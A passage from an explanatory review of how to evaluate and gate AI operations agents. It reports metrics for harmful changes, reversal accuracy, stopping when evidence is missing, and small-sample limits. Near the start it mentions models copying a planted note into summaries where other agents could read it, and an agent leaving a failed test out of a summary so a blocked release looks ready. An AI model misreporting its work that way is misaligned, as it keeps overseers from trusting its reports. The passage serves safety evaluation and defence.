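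The two more resistant models also copied the note into nearly every summary. Neither acted on it often, but another agent reading those summaries might. Mikhalev points out that omitting a failed test from a summary can make a blocked release look ready. The model can do that without any forbidden tool, so it is safer to have ordinary software list the failed tests.

There is even less evidence from operations agents. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 operational systems that use language models. Eight could only read and diagnose, and five could propose or make limited changes. None of the studies tested the whole process of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and reversing it.

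### What evaluations should report

An evaluation should give separate figures for the harmful changes an agent recommends, those it attempts and those that reach the system. Bilal and colleagues ask researchers to report attempted and completed violations separately, and to run the same incidents with and without an attack. They also ask researchers to report how often the checks wrongly halt the work and how much time and money the defences take.

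A team also needs to know whether reversal works. Bilal and colleagues give an invented example with 40 trial changes, of which 20 are harmful and 20 harmless. The software reverses 18 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful changes reversed | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Harmless changes reversed | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| All changes reversed | 20 of 40, or 50% |

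The overall figure alone doesn't show whether the software can tell harmful changes from harmless ones, because software that reversed half of each group would also score 50%. The evaluation should also report how many reversals finished and how long recovery took. False reversals matter more in practice than this example suggests, because most real changes are harmless. If one change in 100 were harmful, the same software would reverse about 11 harmless changes for every harmful one.

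An agent should also stop when it lacks enough evidence. To measure this, Bilal and colleagues suggest taking the share of incidents with missing evidence in which the agent stops, then subtracting the share of incidents with enough evidence in which it stops. In their example, the agent stops in 42 of 50 incidents with missing evidence and in 6 of 50 with enough, so it scores 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that always stopped or never stopped would score 0. Reports should still give both rates, because an agent that stopped in 36 of the 50 incidents with missing evidence and in none of the others would also score 0.72.

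Small tests can make a gate look safer than it is. If no harmful change gets through in 30 independent attempts, the gate's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Bilal and colleagues therefore want safety results reported as counts as well as percentages, including the number of opportunities for harm.

Bilal and colleagues say the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides useful terms for identifying, measuring and monitoring risks. But for operations agents, they want a more specific record of each agent's permitted tools, approval rules, conditions for reversal and safety results over time.
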